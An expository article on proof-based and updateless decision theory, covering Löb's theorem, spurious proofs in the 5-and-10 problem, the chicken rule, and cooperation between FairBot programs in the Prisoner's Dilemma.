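# Updateless decision theory and whether an agent should follow proofs of its own bad outcomes

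## Agents that choose by proving what their actions lead to

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its possible actions. One branch, developed from 2009 on the web forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, deals with idealised agents that are computer programs. Such an agent has its own source code and a full description of its world, and it chooses by proving theorems about what follows from each possible action. Because these theorems are about the agent's own behaviour, they are partly about how the agent reacts to proofs.

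Suppose an agent of this kind comes to a bridge. It gains 10 units of utility (a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent) if it gets across, gains nothing if it stays, and loses 10 if the bridge blows up under it. Before moving, it finds a proof in ordinary arithmetic that if it crosses, the bridge blows up. Should it stay where it is?

It seems obvious that an agent should not cross a bridge if it can prove that crossing ends badly, but Demski (2019) points out in *Troll Bridge* that this proof relies on the agent accepting it as a sufficient reason not to cross. If the agent treated such proofs differently, this one might not exist, and the agent might cross unharmed. Explaining how an agent's attitude towards a proof can help bring the proof into existence takes a model of the agent and one theorem of logic.

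### Two programs

The model comes from *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010). It has two deterministic programs. The world program U takes no input and returns a number, the utility. U calls the agent program A, which returns an action. A can read the source code of both programs. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "A = a implies U = u", then returns the action a from the proved statement with the largest u. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers that is strong enough to express statements about programs and about PA's own proofs. Any agent that chooses in this way is a proof-based agent.

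Slepnev tested the agent on Newcomb's problem. There are two boxes, and the agent may take both or only the second. The first holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the second if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. People who take both tend to get only $1,000, because the predictor has usually foreseen their choice. Many people still reason that they should take both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both is worth $1,000 more in either case.

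Newcomb's problem can be written as a program U that calls the agent's program, A, twice. Let action 1 be taking one box and action 2 taking both. U first calls A to fill the second box, putting in $1,000,000 if A returns 1 and nothing if A returns 2. It then calls A again to determine the payout. PA proves "A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000" and "A = 2 implies U = 1,000". The proofs need no information about how A works, because they only substitute the same value for both calls and compute the result. The $1,001,000 that tempts people to take both boxes would require A to return 1 on the first call and 2 on the second, which is impossible because both calls run the same program. So A takes one box and receives $1,000,000.

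The predictor does not have to run a copy of the agent's code. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, replaces the first call to A with a call to a different program, which computes the same output but may otherwise be unlike A. If PA can prove that the two outputs agree, the same two theorems follow. Nesov also warns that when U is written with an explicit slot for the agent's action, asking only how the result varies with the slot wrongly treats the prediction as fixed. He advises plugging the action back into the program and working out from scratch what depends on what.

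An agent that chooses by searching for proofs never has to locate itself in its environment, which Soares and Fallenstein (2015) count as an advantage in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that considers only what its action causes holds fixed the probability p that the other cooperates. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects whatever p is. A proof-based agent proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, because no proof is available in which the two programs act differently.

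The method works less well when the link between agent and predictor is harder to prove. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) considers pairs in which one program has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms, so that in a sense each can predict the other. A proof-based agent takes one box for the right reasons in one such arrangement but takes both boxes in another.

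### From actions to policies

Slepnev made precise an idea that Wei Dai had put forward a year earlier. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes a decision algorithm S that takes an input X, which is everything the agent remembers and perceives, and returns an output Y. S compares the possible outputs by their logical consequences. If S returns Y on input X, then so does every program equivalent to S, wherever it runs. Dai proposed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would trace these consequences, but left its design open. Slepnev's proof search is one way to build it.

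The theory became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT, because Dai's algorithm omits a step. An ordinary agent that learns something revises its probabilities and then uses them to choose the best action, but Dai's algorithm never revises them. His example is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Dai's algorithm pays even after the coin lands heads, when paying looks like a plain loss of $100, because agents that pay do better on average across both sides of the coin. If Omega predicts accurately, an agent that starts with $100 and would pay ends with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that would refuse ends with $100 either way. The LessWrong encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision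 Theory* notes that agents following the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, refuse once the coin has landed, although they would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

Dai's first version still chose an output for the one input it had received, and that can go wrong. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, cannot communicate, and win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy that asks which button is best "given that my number is 1" has no reason to prefer either. A copy that chooses a whole rule, such as "left on 1, right on 2", wins. Dai therefore changed the theory in 2010 so that the agent chooses a policy: a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation it might make. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as a formula. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the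 algorithm computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible courses of events E, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f. It finds the mapping f* with the highest total before it looks at its input, and on receiving X it returns f*(X). That is UDT in the sense that matters here: the agent picks the policy that looks best before it takes any observation into account, and then follows it.

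Slepnev's A receives no input, so its policy is just an action. Demski prefers the term "proof-based decision theory", arguing that the approach is not centrally a form of UDT. The distinction starts to matter when finding a proof counts as an observation that a policy must cover.

### Implications with a false premise

The statements that A looks for use PA's material implication, in which "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. If P is false, the implication is true whatever Q is, and logicians call it vacuously true. A is deterministic and returns 1 in Newcomb's problem, so "A = 2 implies U = 1,000" is true, but so is "A = 2 implies U = 50,000,000". Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, remarks that in a deterministic universe it is true that any action other than the actual one would have made Santa appear.

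An agent therefore cannot rank its actions by collecting true implications. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post gave an example in which the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An adviser tells the agent that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than action 1 would have paid. Yet both implications were true, the first because the agent never took action 1, and the second because the agent took action 2 and got 5.

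When A is protected, it is because A acts on provable implications and PA usually cannot prove that an untaken action is untaken. Slepnev's argument for this is roughly as follows. If PA proved a second value for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, say "A = 2 implies U = 42", alongside the correct 1,000, then "A = 2" would imply that U is both 42 and 1,000. Anything follows from that contradiction, so PA would also prove "A = 2 implies U = 1,000,000,000". A would find that theorem and return 2 to get the billion. But then "A = 2" would be true and the payoff would be 1,000, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if PA proves only truths and the length limit leaves room for the few extra steps, A finds exactly one value for each action.

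The protection disappears when PA can prove what the agent will do. Soares and Fallenstein give a case with three actions, High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. Their search starts from the best outcome and stops at the first action that provably leads to it. When the search advises a program whose code simply returns Low, PA proves that the program does not return Med, and therefore proves "A = Med implies the outcome is 3". If the search tries Med before High, it recommends Med. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes such a statement as seemingly accidental, since its truth does not depend on how the world responds to agents that take the action. This kind of proof is a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that works only because the agent will not take the action or will act on the proof.

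Slepnev was not satisfied with the length limit either, because nothing about the world determines what it should be. But without a limit, the agent might stop at a spurious proof before it reached a sensible one. His 2011 version gives A an oracle, a hypothetical device that can determine whether PA proves any given statement. It also adds a safeguard called the chicken rule, under which A immediately takes any action that PA proves it will not take. One commenter on the post thought this was a good enough account of "fair" problems, where easy proofs connect actions to outcomes, but not of problems that are even slightly unfair, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs.

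### Löb's theorem

The bridge proof needs something stronger than vacuous implication, and for that one has to separate a statement P from the statement that P is provable. Write □P for the latter. It is a statement of arithmetic, to the effect that some number encodes a PA proof of P. If PA proves P, then PA also proves □P, since checking a given proof is a finite calculation. The converse, "□P implies P", sounds just as innocent: if there is a proof of P, then P. Anyone who trusts PA believes it for every P. But Martin Löb showed that PA can prove it only in the cases where it adds nothing:

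**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves that □P implies P, then PA proves P.

The Open Logic Project, an open logic textbook, introduces the idea behind Löb's theorem with a mock proof that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose X is true. Then the conditional holds, and so does its first half, so Santa exists. This shows that if X is true then Santa exists, which is X itself. So X is true, and Santa exists. In English the argument is a paradox, because a sentence can refer to its own truth. Arithmetic has no predicate for its own truth, but it does have one for provability, and Löb's proof uses the same argument with "provable" in place of "true".

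Assume that PA proves "□P implies P". By a construction due to Kurt Gödel there is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "□L implies P". Now reason inside PA:

1. Suppose □L. Then L has a proof, and so does the equivalent sentence "□L implies P".
2. If L has a proof, then □L has one too, because PA can check the proof of L.
3. Put the two together and P has a proof. So □L implies □P.
4. By the starting assumption □P implies P. So □L implies P.
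5. Step 4 is the sentence L. PA has therefore proved L, and hence proves □L.
6. From □L and step 4, P follows.

Löb's theorem applies to these agents only if PA can prove, from an agent's source code, that the agent tends to act as proofs predict; having the tendency is not enough. A puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* shows why. It writes the theorem as a single implication, "if (□C implies C), then C", which elementary logic turns into "if C is not provable, then C is true". Since 2 = 1 is not provable, it would follow that 2 = 1. The error is replacing "PA proves that □C implies C" with the supposition that □C implies C. Step 5 above moves from L to the provability of L, which is legitimate only if everything L rests on is already a theorem.

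*Löb's theorem*, an entry in the online mathematics wiki nLab, presents Löb's result as a generalisation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. To derive Gödel's theorem from Löb's, let P be "0 = 1". Since PA refutes 0 = 1, the statement "□P implies P" amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this statement, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

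A reader of Slepnev's post wondered why, in Newcomb's problem, A could not itself use the argument that it finds only one value for each action, conclude that it will not take both boxes, and so undermine its own search. The argument is good, but it assumes that PA is consistent. Someone reasoning about A from outside can make that assumption, but A cannot, because it can use only what PA proves.

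Consistency is also weaker than soundness. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it remains consistent when the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is added, but the enlarged system is unsound because that axiom is false. Slepnev's 2011 post originally confused consistency with soundness, and he corrected it after a reader objected. If PA proves that A will not return 1, and A then returns 1, PA is unsound. To be inconsistent, it would also have to prove that A does return 1.

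### Three kinds of proof about an action

"Following a proof" can mean several things, depending on what has a proof.

The simplest case is a proof of "I will do a", formally A = a. This statement contains no utility, and an agent that follows the proof does a without comparing it with anything.

At the bridge, the agent has a proof that a leads to a bad outcome, written "A = a implies U = −10". An agent that follows this proof avoids a, provided some other action has a better proved value. But such a statement need not carry information about the world. From a proof that it will stay put, the agent can derive that crossing leads to −10, because an implication is true whenever its antecedent is false. It can derive that crossing leads to a fortune in the same way.

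A proof that action a is best shows that if A = a then U = u, and that if A is anything else then U is at most u. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev 2012) shows that an agent can't safely act on such a proof. In its example, action 1 gives a utility of 5 and any other action gives 10. The agent calls a proof searcher, and if the searcher returns a valid proof that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Let X be the statement that action 1 yields 5 and that any other action yields at most 5, and let the searcher look only for a proof of X. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is vacuously true because the agent has not taken any other action. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning from the source code, so it proves "□X implies X", and by Löb's theorem it proves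 X. The searcher therefore finds the proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, even though any other action would have given it 10.

Slepnev adds that a bad searcher can arise by accident. If the code that pays out the 10 runs a long computation first, the genuine proof in favour of the better action gets longer, while the spurious proof can ignore that part of the code and stay short. A searcher that starts where proofs are likely to be short may well find the spurious one first.

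### Having a proof and being disposed to obey one

Slepnev's example starts from what the agent would do if it found a proof, not from a proof it already has. *Pitfalls with Proofs* (Casper, 2022) builds an introduction to the subject around this difference, using a robot named Rob who asks whether he should obey proofs about his own actions. One reader objected that Rob has no option to consider, because he will take the action if the proof is valid, and a flawed proof proves nothing. The reader is right about a proof that Rob already has. If PA is sound and proves that Rob will do a, then Rob will do a.

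Casper replied that what matters is what Rob would do if shown such a proof, even if no one ever shows him one. An agent is hypothetically obedient if, on finding a proof that it will take some action, it would take that action. This disposition is a property of the agent's code, which PA can analyze, so PA can prove that if "A = a" is provable, then A = a. Löb's theorem then implies that "A = a" is provable, so the proof the agent was only disposed to obey actually exists. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent takes $5 in this way even though it could simply take $10.

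A system that proves "□P implies P" for every P must be inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem, so another reader suspected a fallacy here. But the argument about Rob needs the implication only for one sentence about his action, and his code guarantees it in that case because he takes the action if he finds the proof. If his program ignored the proof or did the opposite, PA would lack that premise.

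## What happens when an agent commits to obeying proofs

An agent faces a $5 note and a $10 note and may take only one. Its program has three lines, and it uses an oracle to find out what PA proves:

1. If PA proves "A = 5", return 5.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves "A = 10", return 10.
3. Otherwise, work out what each note is worth and return the better one.

The first two lines commit the agent to obeying proofs. A designer might include them because it seems pointless, even contradictory, for an agent to resist a proof of what it will do. The third line handles ordinary choices and would return 10 on its own.

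But the agent never reaches the third line. From line 1, PA can derive that if "A = 5" has a proof, then A returns 5. So PA proves

□(A = 5) → A = 5,

which is the premise of Löb's theorem with "A = 5" in place of P. By the theorem, PA proves A = 5. The oracle reports that the proof exists, and the agent takes the $5.

The argument does not depend on the values of the notes, so the agent would take the first note even if it were worthless. Casper made the argument earlier in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), where he treats the disposition as a weakness that an adversary could exploit. The agent acts on the proof whether an adversary presents it or the agent thinks of it unaided.

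The same reasoning fails for the $10 because of line 1, though it seems to work. If it did work, PA would prove that the agent takes both notes, and since the agent can take only one, PA would be inconsistent. Suppose "A = 10" has a proof. The agent then returns 10 unless "A = 5" also has a proof. Both could have proofs only if PA were inconsistent, and PA cannot prove that it is consistent. So PA cannot prove that □(A = 10) implies A = 10, which Löb's theorem requires. Casper makes this point in a footnote about his robot Rob, who can no longer commit to obeying proofs beyond the first once he can prove that two actions exclude each other.

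No program can keep a commitment to obey every proof about its own action. It has to give some proofs priority, and this program does so through the order of its lines. If lines 1 and 2 were swapped, the agent would take the $10, again because of the order of the lines and not the amount of money.

### The same result without the rule

Few designers would write lines 1 and 2 on purpose. The 5-and-10 problem matters because an agent that only compares the consequences of its actions can behave as if it contained those lines.

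A simple case comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "taking the $5 yields 5, and taking the $10 yields 0". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5, since 5 is greater than 0. That makes the first half of P true, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent does not take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can prove this implication from the agent's source code, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

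In the discussion under *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Demski recalled that someone had once seriously proposed an agent of this kind. A reader could not see the difficulty, since a person would obviously take the $10. Demski asked him to imagine someone who already knows that she will take the $10 and wonders what would happen if she took the $5. She might conclude something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind, but this does no harm because she takes the $10 anyway. The agent instead takes the $5, and it cannot find out that the $10 is better because its absurd conclusions are about the $10.

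Benson-Tilsen gives a fuller derivation for an agent closer to Slepnev's, which looks for a separate implication about each action. The payoff is 5 for taking the $5 and 10 for taking the $10, and the agent has both its own source code and the world's. Asterisks mark the two steps that need an extra assumption.

1. PA proves "A = 5 implies U = 5", because the code of the world says so.
2. PA therefore also proves that this implication has a proof.
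3. (*) PA proves that the agent finds that proof.
4. Now suppose, inside PA, that "A = 5" has a proof.
5. Then "A ≠ 10" has a proof, since the agent takes only one action.
6. Then "A = 10 implies U = 0" has a proof, since anything follows from a statement that PA refutes.
7. (*) Then the agent finds the proof of "A = 10 implies U = 0".
8. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. So □(A = 5) implies A = 5.
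9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 5.

Line 1 of the first program supplied the premise in step 8 directly. This agent has no explicit rule to obey proofs, but it obeys them because a proof that it will take the $5 gives it a worthless reason to rate the $10 poorly.

The starred steps go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it", which requires PA to prove facts about the order in which the agent searches. In step 7, if PA refutes "A = 10", then it proves both "A = 10 implies U = 0" and "A = 10 implies U = 1,000,000". An agent that found the second proof first would take the $10, so PA must prove that if both proofs exist, the agent finds the proof of U = 0 first. Step 3 requires a similar fact about the $5, because PA cannot rule out that it is inconsistent and also proves some other value for taking the $5. Benson-Tilsen points out that the starred steps cannot always be available,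 because if they were, the same derivation with the $5 and $10 swapped would prove A = 10.

Slepnev's original agent avoided the trap because it compared every value it could prove, so a proof of "A ≠ 10" would also have led it to the million. Benson-Tilsen's agent stops at the first value it can prove for each action. It has a list of possible utilities for each action and asks an oracle about them in order, so anyone who knows the lists knows what the agent will find.

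Benson-Tilsen proves that such an agent's choice depends only on two numbers for each action: the action's true utility and the first utility on its list. Leaving ties aside, the agent in the 5-and-10 problem takes the $5 exactly when the first value it tries for the $10 is lower than both 5 and the first value it tries for the $5. If it tries 0 first for the $10 and 5 first for the $5, it takes the $5, as in the derivation above. If it tries 0 first for the $10 and −1 first for the $5, it correctly takes the $10, but only because the order of its lists led it to a different spurious proof, that taking the $5 would yield −1.

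When theorems are about the program searching for their proofs, the order of the search affects which theorems are true. A designer could easily overlook this. Demski remarks that people who build theorem provers think of proofs as a fixed collection to search through, and do not usually ask how the order might affect the truth of the theorems.

### Whether some uncertainty would help

*Embedded Agency* gives two reasons to doubt that an agent is safe from this problem just because it is never quite certain what it will do. First, if the agent is 95% sure that it faces the 5-and-10 problem, the argument can still work within that 95%. Second, being uncertain about an action does not make the agent's beliefs about that action sensible. It might help more if the agent actually took each action with some small probability, since it could then test a false belief about the $10 against what happens.

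One commenter on *Decision Theory* worked out a version of this in which the agent always keeps a tiny probability ε of taking the other note. Suppose the agent finds a proof that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 0. It then takes the $5 with probability 1 − ε and the $10 with probability ε. If the proof were right, the agent would receive 5 − 5ε on average, but it actually receives 5 + 5ε. The proof is wrong about an outcome that now has some chance of occurring, so acting on the proof no longer makes it true, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

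Garrabrant replied with a case in which two agents with the same source code each face the 5-and-10 problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the probability that an agent takes the $10. The agent can prove that its twin makes the same choice, which makes its expected utility 5 + 5p and favours the $10. But it might also prove that its twin takes the $5, which makes its expected utility 5 − 5p and favours the $5. The commenter had not said what the agent should do when two proofs conflict, so Garrabrant supposed that it takes the $5. A proof that both twins take the $5 would then lead both to take it, and Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. The small probability in the agent's own choice does not rule out this spurious statement, because the statement is now about the twin.

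The commenter answered that the twin has its own source of randomness, so neither agent can prove exactly what the other will do. That blocks the proof as Garrabrant stated it. But the remedy then has to cover every program whose behaviour is tied to the agent's, and Garrabrant had objected that the commenter assumed a clean separation between the agent and its surroundings.

### A proof from a bad source

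In these examples the agent does its own searching. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which the previous section described in outline, separates the search from the agent. There are three programs:

- U, the world, runs A on the output of Q. It returns 5 if A returns 1, and 10 otherwise.
- A, the agent, receives a proof and checks it. If it is a valid proof that some action is best, A takes that action. If not, A tries to solve the problem by its own means.
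- Q, the proof searcher, goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of a particular statement X, and returns it.

X is the statement "if A returns 1 then U = 5, and if A returns anything else then U is at most 5".

Q avoids a problem in Slepnev's first attempt, in which A received a proof P and checked what P established about A's response to P. No such proof can exist, because a statement about A's response to P has to contain the text of P, so P would have to be longer than itself. A statement about A's response to the output of Q only has to contain the text of Q, which can be a short program even if the proof it produces is enormous. X mentions Q, and Q searches for X, so each has to contain a description of the other. Programmers can do this by quining, the technique that lets a program refer to its own source code.

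One of Casper's readers raised much the same difficulty about Rob. The reader argued that an agent that responds to proofs is a function of its input, so the proof must show that Rob takes the action when he receives that particular proof, and such a proof might not exist. Casper replied that he had only sketched the argument. Slepnev's Q is one way to fill in the sketch. The difficulty does not arise for the three-line program at the start of this section, because that agent receives no input and only checks whether a proof exists.

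The same argument still applies with Q in place. A proof of X would lead A to return 1, which would make X true. X is therefore provable by Löb's theorem, so A returns 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

A is more careful than an agent that obeys any proof about its own action. It checks that the proof is valid and requires it to show that the action is best, not just that A will take it. A still loses half of the available utility, and the part of its program that might have found the 10 never runs. Slepnev concludes that Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine would have to do more than return valid arguments, because a valid argument can lead the agent to any action.

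A long computation in the branch of U that pays 10 can be enough to make a searcher find the spurious proof first, even if nobody built Q with bad intentions. Slepnev also considers a version where the long branch returns 0 instead of 10. The same searcher may produce the same kind of spurious proof, but now action 1 really is better. The agent chooses correctly for a bad reason, so checking only its choices would not reveal the fault.

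### Whether a proof leaves anything to decide

When a reader objected that a valid proof left Rob no option, Casper pointed to Rob's disposition. How a program could be disposed to defy a correct analysis of itself was also questioned in the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post. One commenter argued that an agent which examines its own algorithm and sees that it takes the $10 should stop there. If the agent's analysis showed it taking the $5 instead, the commenter held, the analysis would be wrong and the agent would need a better tool for analysing algorithms.

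Nesov replied that a program which consults a prediction about itself needs a response to every possible prediction, because the programmer doesn't know which one the program will receive. The programmer can choose any responses without making the program contradictory. For example, if the program includes the line "if the prediction is $5, take the $10", no accurate analysis will predict $5, because that prediction would be false. The program never uses that line, but the line helps determine which predictions can be accurate. The chicken rule depends on the same fact.

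The other objection, that Rob would have to prove the soundness of his own logic, fails because the argument uses only the one implication that his code guarantees. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives an example without such a guarantee, using the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in number theory. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If PA could prove that the hypothesis is true if it is provable in PA, then by Löb's theorem PA would prove the hypothesis, which is false.

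A proof of "A = 5" would make the statement true, because the agent would find the proof and take the $5, whereas a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would have no effect on the numbers.

### FairBot

The theorem that costs the agent $5 can also help two agents that would otherwise both do badly. Two programs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 3 for a lone defector). This time the programs may be different, and each can read the other's source code before acting.

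One way to cooperate safely is to cooperate only with exact copies. A program called CliqueBot does this, and no opponent can exploit it. But it defects against a program that does the same thing in another programming language. Critch points out that even an irrelevant comment in the code would prevent cooperation.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because PA would have had to prove the false statement that the opponent cooperates.

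It's much harder to guess what two FairBots do against each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and neither can go first, so it seems that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, and he admits he got it wrong at first too.

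Two FairBots cooperate with each other. Slepnev proved this in an unpublished 2012 draft, and LaVictoire and colleagues reproduce his proof. Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If C has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so PA proves □C → C. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C, so each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

This proof relies on the two programs being the same, which LaVictoire and colleagues call an accident, so they give a second proof for two separate versions of FairBot. Let A₁ be "the first cooperates with the second" and A₂ be "the second cooperates with the first". From the two programs, PA proves that □A₁ implies A₂ and that □A₂ implies A₁. A proof of "A₁ and A₂" would contain a proof of each half, so □(A₁ and A₂) implies both □A₁ and □A₂, which together imply A₁ and A₂. Löb's theorem then gives A₁ and A₂. The programs can be in different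 languages and use different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything that some suitable common system proves.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could defect and receive 3. LaVictoire and colleagues fix this weakness with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a stronger system proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The stronger system is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to recognize that FairBot meets the second condition. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector only when it finds no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency. The proof that the three-line agent takes the $10 failed for the same reason,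 since it also depended on another proof not existing.

### Searches with a length limit

The FairBot described so far needs an oracle or an endless search. A real program has to stop, so Critch studied FairBot_k, which checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates. The notation □ₖP means "P has a proof of at most k characters".

The unbounded version of Löb's theorem is not enough here. Its proof repeatedly moves from "this has a proof" to "there is a proof that this has a proof", and each move makes the proofs longer. If the proof of cooperation were longer than k characters, FairBot_k would never find it.

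Critch therefore proves a bounded version. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. Suppose that the system proves, for every k, that

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. How fast f(k) must grow depends on how long a proof the system needs to show that a given proof exists. Critch expects that length to be roughly proportional to the length of the given proof for practical theorem provers, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

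Critch follows the steps of Löb's proof, counting characters at each one. He takes a second limit g(k), smaller than f(k), and constructs a sentence ψ(k) that the system proves equivalent to "□_g(k) ψ(k) implies p(k)". This sentence replaces the sentence L from the unbounded proof. If f(k) is large enough to allow the longer proofs, the same steps establish ψ(k) for all sufficiently large k.

Critch then uses a single proof that covers all those values of k at once. That proof has some fixed length N. Proving ψ(k) for a particular k only requires adding a line that names k, which takes about log k characters in binary. For large k the total length is below g(k), so □_g(k) ψ(k) is true and the system can prove it. Together with ψ(k), this gives p(k).

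For FairBot_k, let p(k) be the statement that it cooperates with itself. By definition, □ₖp(k) implies p(k), so two copies cooperate once k is above the threshold. If k is too small, both proof searches fail and both copies defect. Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, which cooperate with each other if each is written to cooperate whenever it finds a proof of the other's cooperation within a length limit that is higher for longer opponents.

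Nobody has worked out how large k has to be. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this among its open problems for mathematicians. To find an explicit threshold, someone would first have to show that a condition Critch's theorem relies on holds for a specific proof system, and then use a repaired version of the argument for cooperation. Levine also suggests a more modest start by running bounded searches in a weak system and recording the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

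The cooperation result now has a machine-checked proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) define a concrete proof system and check their results in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. They confirm that the bounded FairBot, which they call DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates with itself for large k.

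### Which statement the proof makes true

Duclaux and colleagues also study the reverse of this program. CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks for a proof that its opponent defects and cooperates if it finds none. If two CupodBots both found nothing, both would cooperate.

But Duclaux and colleagues prove that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a pair of programs also swaps their actions. DupocBot cooperates with itself for large k, so CupodBot must defect against itself for large k. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that CupodBot defects, and each program finds it before reaching its default of cooperating. The three-line agent lost its $10 in the same way, because it never reached the line that would have made a sensible choice. When a DupocBot meets a CupodBot with the same limit k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever k is.

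Whether Löb's theorem helps an agent depends on which statement the agent's program acts on. FairBot's designer chose a statement worth making true. In the 5-and-10 problem, the order of the search determined which statement the agent acted on, and no one had considered whether the result would be good.

It also matters whose action the statement is about. Suppose FairBot instead cooperated whenever it found a proof of its own cooperation. Against any opponent, a proof that this new program cooperates would make it cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof would exist. The program would cooperate with every opponent, and would get 0 against one that always defects. The original FairBot is safe because it needs a proof that its opponent cooperates. Löb's theorem can provide one only if the opponent's program responds to proofs in the right way, and a program that always defects does not.

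FairBot can still look foolish for cooperating once it has proved that its opponent will cooperate, since defecting would bring 3 instead of 2. Critch considers two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time, so that neither answer has a causal effect on the other. Even then, neither could gain by defecting, because no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, as long as the proof system is sound. A FairBot that defected after finding its proof would be a different program, and its opponent would not have found a proof that it cooperates.

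## The rule of doing whatever one is proved not to do

In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent rates the $10 at 0 because PA proves that the agent will not take it, and anything follows from assuming an action that never happens. Nesov's remedy ensures that PA has no such proof. Before comparing any utilities, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action at once.

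Nesov had formulated the rule by April 2011 as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls it "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

The rule sounds reckless. Suppose one of the agent's options is to jump off a cliff. A sensible agent will not jump, so one might expect PA to prove that it will not, and then the rule would make it jump. The following argument shows why this never happens:

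1. Suppose PA proves "A ≠ jump".
2. The oracle reports the proof, so the agent jumps.
3. "A ≠ jump" is therefore false, and PA has proved a falsehood.
4. But PA is sound, so it proves no falsehoods. Therefore PA has no proof of "A ≠ jump".

The agent then compares utilities, finds that jumping is bad, and stays where it is. PA cannot prove that the agent will not jump, even though this is true. The agent never acts on its rule to jump if PA proves it won't, but the rule has to be in its code because step 2 depends on it.

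### Slepnev's halting-oracle agent

The oracle in Slepnev's 2011 model can tell whether a program ever stops, but the agent uses it only to learn what PA can prove. The agent runs three steps:

1. If PA proves "A ≠ a" for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a number u such that PA proves "A = a implies U = u". If some action has no such number, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

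In Newcomb's problem, PA proves the right values, 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both. If PA is sound, it proves no other values. Suppose it also proved "A = 1 implies U = 42". U cannot be both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA would prove "A ≠ 1". Step 1 would then return 1, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The agent therefore takes one box. The same argument covers other simple problems, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs.

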